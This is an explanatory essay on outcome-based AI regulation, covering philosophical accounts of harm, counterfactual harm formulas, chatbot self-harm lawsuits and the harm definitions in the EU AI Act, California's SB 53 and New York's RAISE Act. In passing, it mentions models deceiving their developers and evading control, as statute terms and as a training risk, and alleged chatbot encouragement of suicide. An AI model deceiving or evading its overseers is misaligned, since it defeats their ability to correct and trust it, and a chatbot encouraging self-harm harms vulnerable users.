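# Measuring the harms of AI: who defines harm and who decides what risk is acceptable

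## Policy that aims at outcomes, and the questions it raises

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) can apply to systems above a certain size, require companies to take certain steps when they build or run a system, or address what happens to people once the system is in use. Outcome-based policy takes the third approach. It tries to limit the harm that AI systems do, whatever their computing power, design or abilities.

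A policy that aims at outcomes needs a definition of harm, a way to measure it, an estimate of how likely it is, and a limit on acceptable risk. Engineers, statisticians and doctors can supply some of this, but the rest depends on what people value, so it matters who decides it.

### Rules on models, procedures and results

Millions of people use general-purpose chatbots for homework, recipes and computer code, and a small share of them also talk to the chatbots about hurting themselves. A legislator worried about those conversations could write several quite different laws.

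One option is to apply rules to the model, the trained program underneath the chatbot. The computing used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are elementary calculations. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that regulators use computing power as a proxy for a model's abilities because governments often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released. Under such a law, the developer of a large model that has never hurt anybody has these extra duties, while the developer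 of a small chatbot that talks a teenager into self-harm does not.

A legislator could instead prescribe procedures. California did this in 2025 with SB 243, a law on chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, an operator may not let such a chatbot talk with users unless the operator maintains a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. That figure counts the operator's actions and could change even if the number of users who come to harm did not. The law does let injured people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but they must trace the injury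 to a breach of one of the law's duties.

An outcome rule would start from the injury. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, class data protection law and British financial regulation as outcome-based, meaning that a firm must achieve a stated result and, in theory, the reason for a failure is irrelevant. The Dutch data protection regulator took this approach with the country's tax authority, whose automated scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that the discrimination came from a poorly understood model, not a human decision. The regulator rejected this defence, holding that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

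Even so, outcome rules tend to become less strict in practice. Regulators publish guidance, firms that follow it can expect leniency, and no system of internal controls prevents every failure. Reed and colleagues conclude that the standard in practice is something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. The outcome required by data protection law is also one that a regulator can judge without adding up injuries, namely fair and lawful processing of personal data. A rule meant to limit harm itself would require the regulator to assess those injuries too.

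Actual laws mix these targets, because what triggers a rule can differ from what it requires. A fact about the model triggers the AI Act's extra duties, but those duties are mostly procedures. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined all three targets. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP, required their developers to submit safety plans, and imposed a duty of reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the law applied to companies than to models, for instance to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced AI.

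### Hazard, harm and risk

An outcome rule can operate before or after a harm. After an injury, a court can ask what caused it. A regulator acting beforehand has to work with forecasts, and safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for those.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, gives the usual definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The chatbot's ability to encourage suicide is a hazard from the day of release, even if it never does so. Harm is a bad effect on someone or something that matters. ISO/IEC limit it to injury or ill health in people and damage to property or the environment, while OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, also counts adverse effects on animals, infrastructure and businesses. Philosophers disagree about harm at a more basic level, and legislators have written their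 own definitions.

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. Probability is how likely it is to happen, and ISO/IEC break this down into three parts:

- exposure to the hazard (how many people in distress talk to the chatbot, and for how long);
- the occurrence of a hazardous event (the chatbot gives one of them a dangerous reply);
- the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm (a parent notices, or the user rings a helpline).

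Only the second of these depends mainly on how the model behaves. The same model, with the same rate of dangerous replies, can pose very different risks in an accountant's office and in a teenager's bedroom at night.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the "probability of an occurrence of harm" combined with "the severity of that harm", which is almost exactly the engineers' formula. None of the article's 68 definitions defines harm, and the article doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. A common method is to multiply each possible harm's severity by its probability and add up the products, which gives the expected harm. By this method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a thousand people equals the certain death of one person, but whether a government should treat the two alike is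 a separate question.

Safeguards reduce risk but don't eliminate it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. ISO/IEC accept that every product has some, and consider a product safe if its risk is tolerable. A chatbot could therefore count as safe and still occasionally cause harm.

### The case for aiming at results

One argument for outcome rules is that legislators would not have to decide what counts as AI or how to build it. In *Before lawmakers regulate AI, they must define it* (Cheng, 2023), the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Mądry says, "We are worried about outcomes, so let's talk about outcomes". He gives the example of hiring software. If there is evidence that the software discriminated against an applicant, the law can settle who is responsible. Mądry doubted that legislators could make those decisions about AI anyway, since even engineers at the leading companies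 did not know how best to prevent bad results.

Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that rules about technique go out of date, cover the wrong systems, and encourage evasion. A threshold on computing power, for example, can cover a harmless climate model and miss a bot that spreads misinformation but needs little computing power. Seed producers evaded the European Union's rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA by turning to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and yield crops with similar commercial traits. Those crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

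Wang and Barocas argue that general-purpose AI makes the problem worse because one model can write children's stories, draft contracts and check code. The dangers in these uses have little in common. The features the uses share are technical, such as the size of the model, so a rule that covers all of them tends to rely on those features, which reveal little about any particular danger.

OpenAI's o1, released in the same month as the veto of SB 1047, gives this argument some support. Its performance improved with the computing time it used on each question, not only with the amount used in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that a smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold, although it could beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They add that counting training operations also involves choices, such as whether to include the computing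 used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers had to restart.

Rules about use and impact can still be burdensome, and they reach more people when they define an effect more broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill against algorithmic discrimination that would have required impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected someone's access to a job or a service. On their reading, an employer who only advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

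### Harms that come too late to correct

The main objection to outcome-based policy is that some harms cannot be corrected after they happen. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American legislators, contrasts measures that prevent harm with measures that respond to it. Responding lets a society learn from what went wrong, but it helps little when the damage is permanent or arrives very fast, as with a death, a cyberattack on a power grid, or a forged video in the last days of an election. It also shifts the initial burden from developers, who would have paid for precautions, to victims, who must seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive.

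Slow harms raise the opposite difficulty, because the technology may be everywhere by the time anyone notices them. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* illustrates this with the dispute over whether smartphones caused a decline in teenagers' mental health. If phones and social media did cause the decline, no single release was responsible, and a regulator who examined each product in turn would have found nothing worth stopping.

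In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for acting on the most advanced models before they do damage. They argued that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and that preventing the misuse of a released model is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive would develop during training, so a rule about use could not prevent it. Users would have little chance of detecting this tendency and might themselves be deceived.

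Wang and Barocas accept much of this. Taking nuclear safety as their model, they would allow rules on technical features under three conditions: rules on use and impact are demonstrably impractical for the danger; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The reply is a good argument against waiting for injuries, but a much weaker one against reasoning about outcomes, because severity, plausibility and the balance of benefits and costs are all judgements about outcomes. A legislator who limits computing power has forecast harm, even if the forecast never appears in the law. The evidence for such forecasts varies, and for an unprecedented catastrophe it may be so thin that nobody can assign a credible probability.

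Leicht's other objections would still apply if policy aimed to prevent harms rather than respond to them. One is that liability law does not offset one person's injury against the help a system gave thousands of others, so it cannot weigh a model's harms against its benefits. Another is that results become harder to trace to anyone's decision as AI systems act more independently. Leicht would therefore regulate the inputs to AI and the companies that control them, and accept "some preventable near-future harms" as a result. A policy could try to meet the first objection by counting benefits as well as harms, but then there would be even more to measure and compare.

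### Four questions about one chatbot

Chatbots that talk about self-harm are already the subject of lawsuits. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits against the company, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations about harm that has already happened. A policy meant to prevent the next case has to answer four questions.

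A death counts as harm on any definition. It is less clear whether a chatbot harms a user who comes away a little more hopeless, gives up friends for it, or wants to talk but gets a refusal and a helpline number. The Institute for Law & AI notes that clinical addiction and heavy use are easy to confuse, and that chatbots may also widen access to mental health support. Deciding what counts as harm does not look like a technical question.

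Measuring harm can depend on judgments about what counts as a good reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the company's updated model gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. The company graded the replies against its own description of good behaviour, and the results don't show what happened to the users. When clinicians rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

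To estimate how likely a chatbot is to cause harm, a researcher needs a baseline, meaning a situation to compare with. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the figure considerably. Even an exact figure would measure exposure rather than risk, because the estimate does not include a baseline. Some of those 1,500 people would be in danger even if chatbots did not exist, and some may be safer for having one to talk to.

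The remaining question is how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a stricter setting would prevent one death a year but also cut off ten thousand people who only wanted someone to listen. Even if both numbers were accurate, the company would still have to choose whether to use it. ISO/IEC tie tolerable risk to "the current values of society", which an engineer probably cannot look up. For now, OpenAI writes its own description of a good reply, and California's legislators have required a protocol without stating how much risk may remain once it is in place.

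## What it is to harm someone

The engineers' definition of harm as a bad effect provides no way to tell whether an effect is bad. Suppose a user confides in a chatbot every night and ends the year lonelier than most people of the same age. The user may still be less lonely than at the start of the year, or less lonely than they would have been without the chatbot. Whether the chatbot harmed the user depends on which of these comparisons matters, if any.

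Philosophers also separate harm from harming. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the example of Ann, who throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. The broken nose is the harm, and throwing the stone is the harming. An outcome rule needs an account of both, because a regulator has to recognise a bad outcome and then connect it to something a company did.

### The main definitions

The definition with the most supporters is the counterfactual comparative account. In the version given in *Harm* (Hanna 2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of the event. A possible world is an imagined course of events, and the closest is the one that differs least from the real one. The word "overall" is needed because an event can be bad in one respect but good on balance.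 Life-saving surgery harms the patient by cutting them open, which philosophers call pro tanto harm, but it leaves them better off.

The account explains why a painless death is usually bad for the person who dies, because they lose the good years they would have had. It also seems to work with any theory of what makes a life go well. De Villiers-Botha (2018) calls this neutrality an illusion in *Harm*, because people's judgments about harm already depend on their ideas of well-being.

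On causal accounts, an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, consider three meanings of "bad state" and find a counterexample to each:

- **Bad in itself, like pain.** Killing someone painlessly would then normally be harmless, since most philosophers don't regard being dead as a state that is bad in itself.
- **Worse than before.** A mother drugs her recovering child so that the illness becomes chronic. The child's well-being stays where it was, so she has not harmed the child.
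- **A state without which the person would be better off.** A hundred people queue to cure a sick man, who can take only one pill. The first ninety-nine pills are equally good, and the last one also tastes of strawberries. The first person in the queue cures him. Had he not ended up in exactly that state of health, he would have had the strawberry pill and been slightly better off, so the person who cured him harmed him.

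Some lawyers still defend the comparison with an earlier time. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), a law review article, favours it for deciding whether someone suffered harm, but argues that courts should often set compensation by what would have happened without the wrong. A single lawsuit could then use one baseline to establish harm and another to set compensation.

Seana Shiffrin rejects comparative accounts of harm. According to Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), she holds that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it conflicts substantially with their will or opens a severe gap between their will and the condition. Rabenberg replies that mice can certainly be harmed, though they probably have no will. Breaking the arm of a person too depressed to want anything also harms them. And a parent who orders a child out of the mud thwarts the child's will without harming the child.

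A broader non-comparative account would set an acceptable level for health, friendship and other parts of a good life, and count anyone below it as harmed. That solves the problem with the mice example. But a brain injury that reduces a genius to average intelligence is surely a harm, even though average intelligence is not a bad state.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, wanted a definition of harm that would help legislators decide what they may punish. He thought the relevant sense of harm for criminal law was a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Such a setback worsens the condition of something the person has a stake in and also violates their rights. A shop that wins customers from a rival by charging less sets back the rival's interests but does not harm the rival in this sense.

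Ben Bradley objects to defining harm in moral terms. A boulder that rolls down a hill by itself injures a walker just as badly as one that somebody pushed. Feinberg's definition excludes the first injury, which makes sense for deciding whom to punish. The definition is less suitable for counting injuries, because a regulator would first have to decide which conduct was wrongful.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

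The counterfactual account has trouble with preemption, where one cause produces a bad outcome just before another would have done so. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him overall, because he would have been no better off without it.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military example. A drone's software cannot tell a refugee camp from the neighbouring camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees, and the drone bombs the refugees. The rebels would have killed them anyway, but it is hard to accept that the drone did them no harm.

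Hanna defends the account by distinguishing harm in one respect from overall harm. The heart attack is harmful in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of his future, but it is not harmful overall. Leaving pain aside, Batman would have little reason to care which of the two killed him. Bradley grants that this reply has some force.

Alastair Norcross's example is harder for Hanna. Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he hadn't been taking anger management classes, so on the counterfactual account the choking was good for Phil.

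Hanna accepts that verdict if Knight couldn't control himself. If Knight acted freely, Hanna changes the comparison to the closest world in which Knight does not freely perform an act of the same type. The agent's most basic intention determines the type. Knight's intention was to hurt Phil, so the right comparison is with a world in which he doesn't try to hurt Phil at all.

This gives the right answer about Knight, but it depends on intentions, and it is unclear whose intentions would count when judging the output of an automated system. The underlying problem matters in practice to regulators because, under the original account, a company could defend a dangerous product by showing that it would otherwise have released a worse one.

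Daniel Immerman proposed a simpler comparison between what happened to the person and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to them. By this comparison, the choking is also a harm. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account fails when an agent does several things at once.

Non-comparative accounts of harm handle the Knight case more easily, because being choked is painful and conflicts with Phil's will. Feinberg's definition requires that the act both wrong Phil and set back his interests. The choking plainly wrongs him, but Rabenberg lists Feinberg among the influential defenders of the counterfactual view, and on that view it is unclear whether Knight set back Phil's interests.

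### Benefits that never arrive

Omissions raise the opposite problem, because the counterfactual account seems to count too much as harm. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed Robin. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone does not harm them.

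Hanna replies that the account applies to events, and a failure to act is not obviously an event. Batman does not harm Robin every time he fails to help him. But changing his mind about the clubs is an event, and Hanna accepts that it harms Robin a little. The Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, and he prevents it only by changing Batman's mind. If the Joker's persuasion was harmful, so was Batman's change of mind. Anyone who finds this excessive can set a minimum size below which a loss doesn't count as harm.

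De Villiers-Botha objects that Hanna's reply rewards thoughtlessness. If Batman considers giving Robin $100 and decides against it, he may have harmed Robin. If the idea never occurs to him, there is no event and therefore no harm. By the same reasoning, Batman does not harm Robin if he finds him drowning and it never occurs to him to help. A safety rule based on this reasoning would discourage companies from considering safeguards, because omitting a safeguard could count as harm only if the company had considered it.

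Feinberg's definition gives clearer answers here. Robin has no right to the golf clubs, so keeping them does not harm him, whereas a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer fails in a duty and so does harm the swimmer. But somebody must first decide who owes what to whom, and that is most of what is disputed when a chatbot doesn't mention a helpline to a suicidal user.

Johansson and Risberg think it is unclear whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs. They define an event as harming someone if it adversely affects that person's well-being, and they consider it a virtue of this definition that it leaves unclear cases unclear. They may well be right about the ordinary concept of harm. But a regulator who has to produce a number can't leave out the unclear cases, and can't tell from "adversely affects" how to count them.

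### Whether to abandon the notion

Bradley concluded from such cases that moral theorists should stop using the notion of harm. He set seven tests for a definition of harm, and Rabenberg lists them. The definition should fit the clear cases, apply to different kinds of beings, and identify what all harms have in common. It should not presuppose that harming is wrong or rely on a particular theory of well-being. It should also make harm something people have reason to care about, both for their own sake and morally.

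Bradley thinks the counterfactual account of harm comes closest to being right, but that it fails in cases of preemption and omission. He calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants philosophers to abandon the concept, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance they once believed escaped from burning things.

Hanna answers that some of these expectations are too high. Philosophers tend to think of the worst harms, and so assume that every harm matters a great deal. A definition may do no more than identify harms, and we would then use theories of rights and well-being to judge which are serious.

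A regulator could partly follow Bradley by listing outcomes, such as deaths, hospital admissions and lost wages, without using the word "harm". This would avoid arguments about cases like the golf clubs, but somebody would still have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the product to say how many of the deaths to attribute to it.

Preemption and omission are special cases, and a defender of the counterfactual account might accept the account's problems with them. Adam Wingårdh, a PhD student at the London School of Economics, objects to how the account handles ordinary cases in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). According to the abstract, in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been better off.

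In *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, Pitcovski and Peet (2022) had already described one way such gaps arise. Ruth is driving through a wood and plans to toss a coin at the next junction. If she turns right, she will very probably find treasure. If she turns left, a gang will very probably kidnap and enslave her. She dies before she reaches the junction. The two continuations are equally close to what really happened, so there is no fact about whether she would have been better off alive.

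Pitcovski and Peet can accept that result for Ruth. They worry that if the laws of physics involve chance, almost every death is like hers, because a few of the equally close continuations contain some freak event that leaves the survivor in lifelong agony. If the possible continuations of a life are worth 2, 4, 6 and −10, death could be anything from a loss of 6 to a gain of 10. One repair is to ignore the freak continuations and go by what happens in most of them. They argue that when the real course of events is itself a freak one, the absence of a real benefit can then count as a benefit too.

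For policy, these objections seem to weaken claims about individuals more than claims about populations. A court may have to decide whether a particular user would have lived, but a statistician can compare death rates in two large groups without settling that question for any member. Those rates might be enough for a regulator who only wanted the net change in deaths, but the same rates are compatible with very different numbers of people harmed.

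### One disease, two treatments

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills 50% of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of this 40% die, or 20% of all patients. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1 because it never harms anyone.

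Their definition compares an action with a default action, which here is no treatment. The harm is how much better off the patient would have been without treatment, or zero if the patient would have been no better off. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the share of patients who die after treatment and would have lived without it.

The only patients who die under Treatment 1 are those on whom it had no effect, and they would have died without it anyway, so it harms 0% of patients. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% (0.2 × 0.5).

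*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also finds Treatment 1 less harmful, but puts the harm at 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. It compares each treatment with all the other options, not only with doing nothing. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those patients, so choosing Treatment 1 caused the deaths of 16% of all patients (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). The remaining 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, so they are not counted as harmed.

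Beckers and colleagues also use a different test of causation. Richens and colleagues use the but-for test, under which a treatment causes a death if the patient would have lived without it. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to stay as they actually were while the treatment changes. For example, Treatment 2 might kill a patient whom the disease would have killed later. The disease did not actually kill this patient, because the drug killed them first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the drug, the patient lives. The drug therefore caused the death on this test, just as the drone caused the refugees' deaths. Every death after Treatment 2 either is of this kind or passes the but-for test, which gives the full 20%.

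The table separates the two choices. Its first and last rows give the published figures. The middle rows apply the same probabilities to the other combinations, with survival as the standard for being unharmed.

| Options compared | Test of causation | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment only (Richens and colleagues) | But-for | 0% | 10% |
| No treatment only | Allows for preemption | 0% | 20% |
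| All available options | But-for | 16% | 16% |
| All available options (Beckers and colleagues) | Allows for preemption | 16% | 20% |

The wider comparison accounts for the whole rise from 0% to 16% for Treatment 1. On its own, it would also make the two treatments equally harmful, because with Treatment 2, as with Treatment 1, 4% of patients would have died under every option. Only the different causal test makes Treatment 2 more harmful again, even though what happens to each patient is the same in every row.

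All the multiplications assume that a patient's response to one option is independent of their response to the others. No ordinary trial can check this, because each patient gets only one option. If Treatment 2 killed only people whom the disease would have killed anyway, the figure in the first row would fall from 10% to 0%. If it killed only people who would have recovered, the figure would rise to 20%. Survival in the trial would be 80% in every case. Both teams also assume that each patient has a definite outcome under each option, and Wingårdh thinks facts of this kind are usually missing.

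Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default because a hospital that turned every patient away would then harm nobody, even though half the patients would die. Richens and colleagues can partly answer this because they don't recommend minimising harm alone. Their rule subtracts expected harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from expected survival, where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause harm than to miss an equal benefit. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 is worth giving unless λ is above 3. The objection is much stronger against a law that limits how many people are harmed and ignores how many are helped.

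### The default utility

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. Suppose that action *x*, rather than an alternative *x′*, caused outcome *o* rather than outcome *o′*. Write *u* for the utility of an outcome and *d* for the default utility. The harm relative to that alternative is

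max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*)).

The harm to a person is how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is worse for them. If it doesn't fall below that level, the harm is zero. If several alternatives meet the causal test, the harm is the largest value any of them gives, and if none does, there is no harm.

Their example is a waiter who serves a $100 meal where the customary tip is 20%. The waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves all of it, she does not harm the waiter, because she could not have done better. If she leaves only $1 of it, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more is harmless, although $30 would be better for the waiter. The default thus separates harming someone from failing to be generous, the distinction needed in the golf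 clubs case. If the default is Robin's life without the clubs, Batman does no harm by keeping them.

Changing the default can also reverse a decision, even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a small probability *p* of killing the patient (utility 0) and otherwise restores full health (utility 1). If the default is full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of only *p*, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the medicine is less harmful.

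Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength. On their analysis, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life can be disagreeing about the right default. That is a useful diagnosis, but the formula can't determine which default to use, because the causal model doesn't supply *d*.

### What a regulator has to settle before counting

In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy.

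An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose the system misses 20 operable tumours in a year. Human doctors would have caught 8 of those but missed 18 others that the system found.

- Compared with a correct reading of every scan, the system harmed 20 patients.
- Compared with human doctors, patient by patient, it harmed 8 and benefited 18.
- Compared with human doctors in total, it prevented 10 missed tumours and did no net harm.
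- Compared with no scan at all, it harmed nobody, if all 20 tumours would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

If a law allowed at most ten harmed patients a year, the system would violate it by the first count but comply by the others. Better data about the scans would not settle which count to use.

For such a limit to mean anything, the regulator therefore has to say which outcomes count, how bad each one is, what level of well-being people are entitled to expect, and which alternatives to compare with. The regulator also has to choose a causal test for harms that would have happened anyway, and decide how to treat failures to act and whether one patient's gain can cancel another's loss. (Who the harmed patients are may also matter, but more to whether the harm is acceptable than to how much harm there is.) AI companies make one of these choices when they count only marginal risk, the risk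 a model adds to what would exist without it.

Once these choices are made, statisticians can estimate the outcomes under each option, though a count of harmed individuals will still rest on assumptions that no trial can test. The choices are mostly about what people owe one another. Beckers and colleagues note that, while the European Union was preparing its AI Act, the European Commission reported that stakeholders thought it was important to define harm. The finished Act does not define it, so whoever applies the Act has to choose the baseline.

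## Who writes the definitions of AI harm

The AI Act lists what it protects and which events companies must report, but it never defines harm. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted that list in 2024. American state legislators, an international organisation and the AI companies have written their own definitions. An event can count as a serious incident under one definition and not count at all under another.

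### Europe's list and the OECD's

The EU AI Act's stated aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Its preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, adds that harm "might be material or immaterial" and can be physical, psychological, societal or economic. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that fundamental rights include human dignity, non-discrimination, data protection, a fair trial and good administration. The Act also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment, so almost any complaint about an AI system would fall under at least one of these categories.

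The duty to report is narrower. In the European Commission's copy of the definitions, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of Union law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

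This closely resembles a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces. For the OECD, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disrupted infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident requires a worse version of one of these, such as a death. If the event is only potentially harmful, the OECD calls it an AI hazard. (ISO/IEC use "hazard" for a source of harm, not an event.)

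The OECD's list includes labour rights, intellectual property and harm to communities, which the European list does not mention. The OECD also counts harm from the mere use of a system, while the European definition requires an incident or malfunction. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, so a system that hurts people while working as its designers intended fits the OECD's definition more easily.

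The legislators left the word "serious" undefined, so European Commission officials have had to work out much of its meaning. Under their draft, harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital or causes a mental illness that impairs daily life. Damage to property is serious only if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The legislators did not apply the word to breaches of rights, but the Commission does, and would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale".

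The draft also includes a causal test, under which an incident causes a harm if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have, without the incident. The words "concrete form" seem to deal with preemption, where another cause would have led to a similar harm anyway. If a faulty system kills a patient on Monday whom a disease would have killed on Tuesday, the system would still count as the cause, because the death from disease would have been a different death.

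Companies make some judgements about risk themselves. The EU AI Act classes systems in certain sensitive areas as high-risk, but a company can exempt its system by finding that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the legislators nor the Commission has set out a method for calculating risk. They warn that if companies may choose the method, they could engage in "risk hacking" by picking one that puts their system in a lower category.

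### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

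- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The first limit is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify. Summaries often shorten this limit to 50 deaths.

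The law's definition sets a baseline by excluding the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. The other source can't be another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of the same broad type. So a developer can argue that a textbook contains the same instructions, but not that a rival's chatbot would have provided them.

The limits changed while legislators were working on them. A California State Assembly committee analysis from summer 2025 gives a limit of more than 100 people, and a later one gives 50. The vetoed SB 1047 had set the damage limit at $500 million. The findings at the start of SB 53 do not explain why the final limits are 50 people and $1 billion.

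New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its own law on advanced models, in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison, reports that the act defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the changes replaced much of the text with California's.

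The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including both limits. New York adds that a fall in share value is not property damage, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

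Both laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which are much smaller. A single death or injury counts if it results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or from a loss of control over the model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

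### The limit that Google DeepMind left to society

Companies also need definitions of harm, if only to decide which dangers deserve the most caution. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches highly skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. For ordinary risks, they favour releasing a system in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. They think this isn't enough for severe harms, which they define as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity".

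Google DeepMind deliberately leaves open where severe harm begins. It doesn't count a self-driving car crash as severe, because human drivers crash regularly, but it does count the permanent destruction of humanity. Whether a harm between these extremes is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but a matter for society, guided by society's tolerance for risk and idea of harm.

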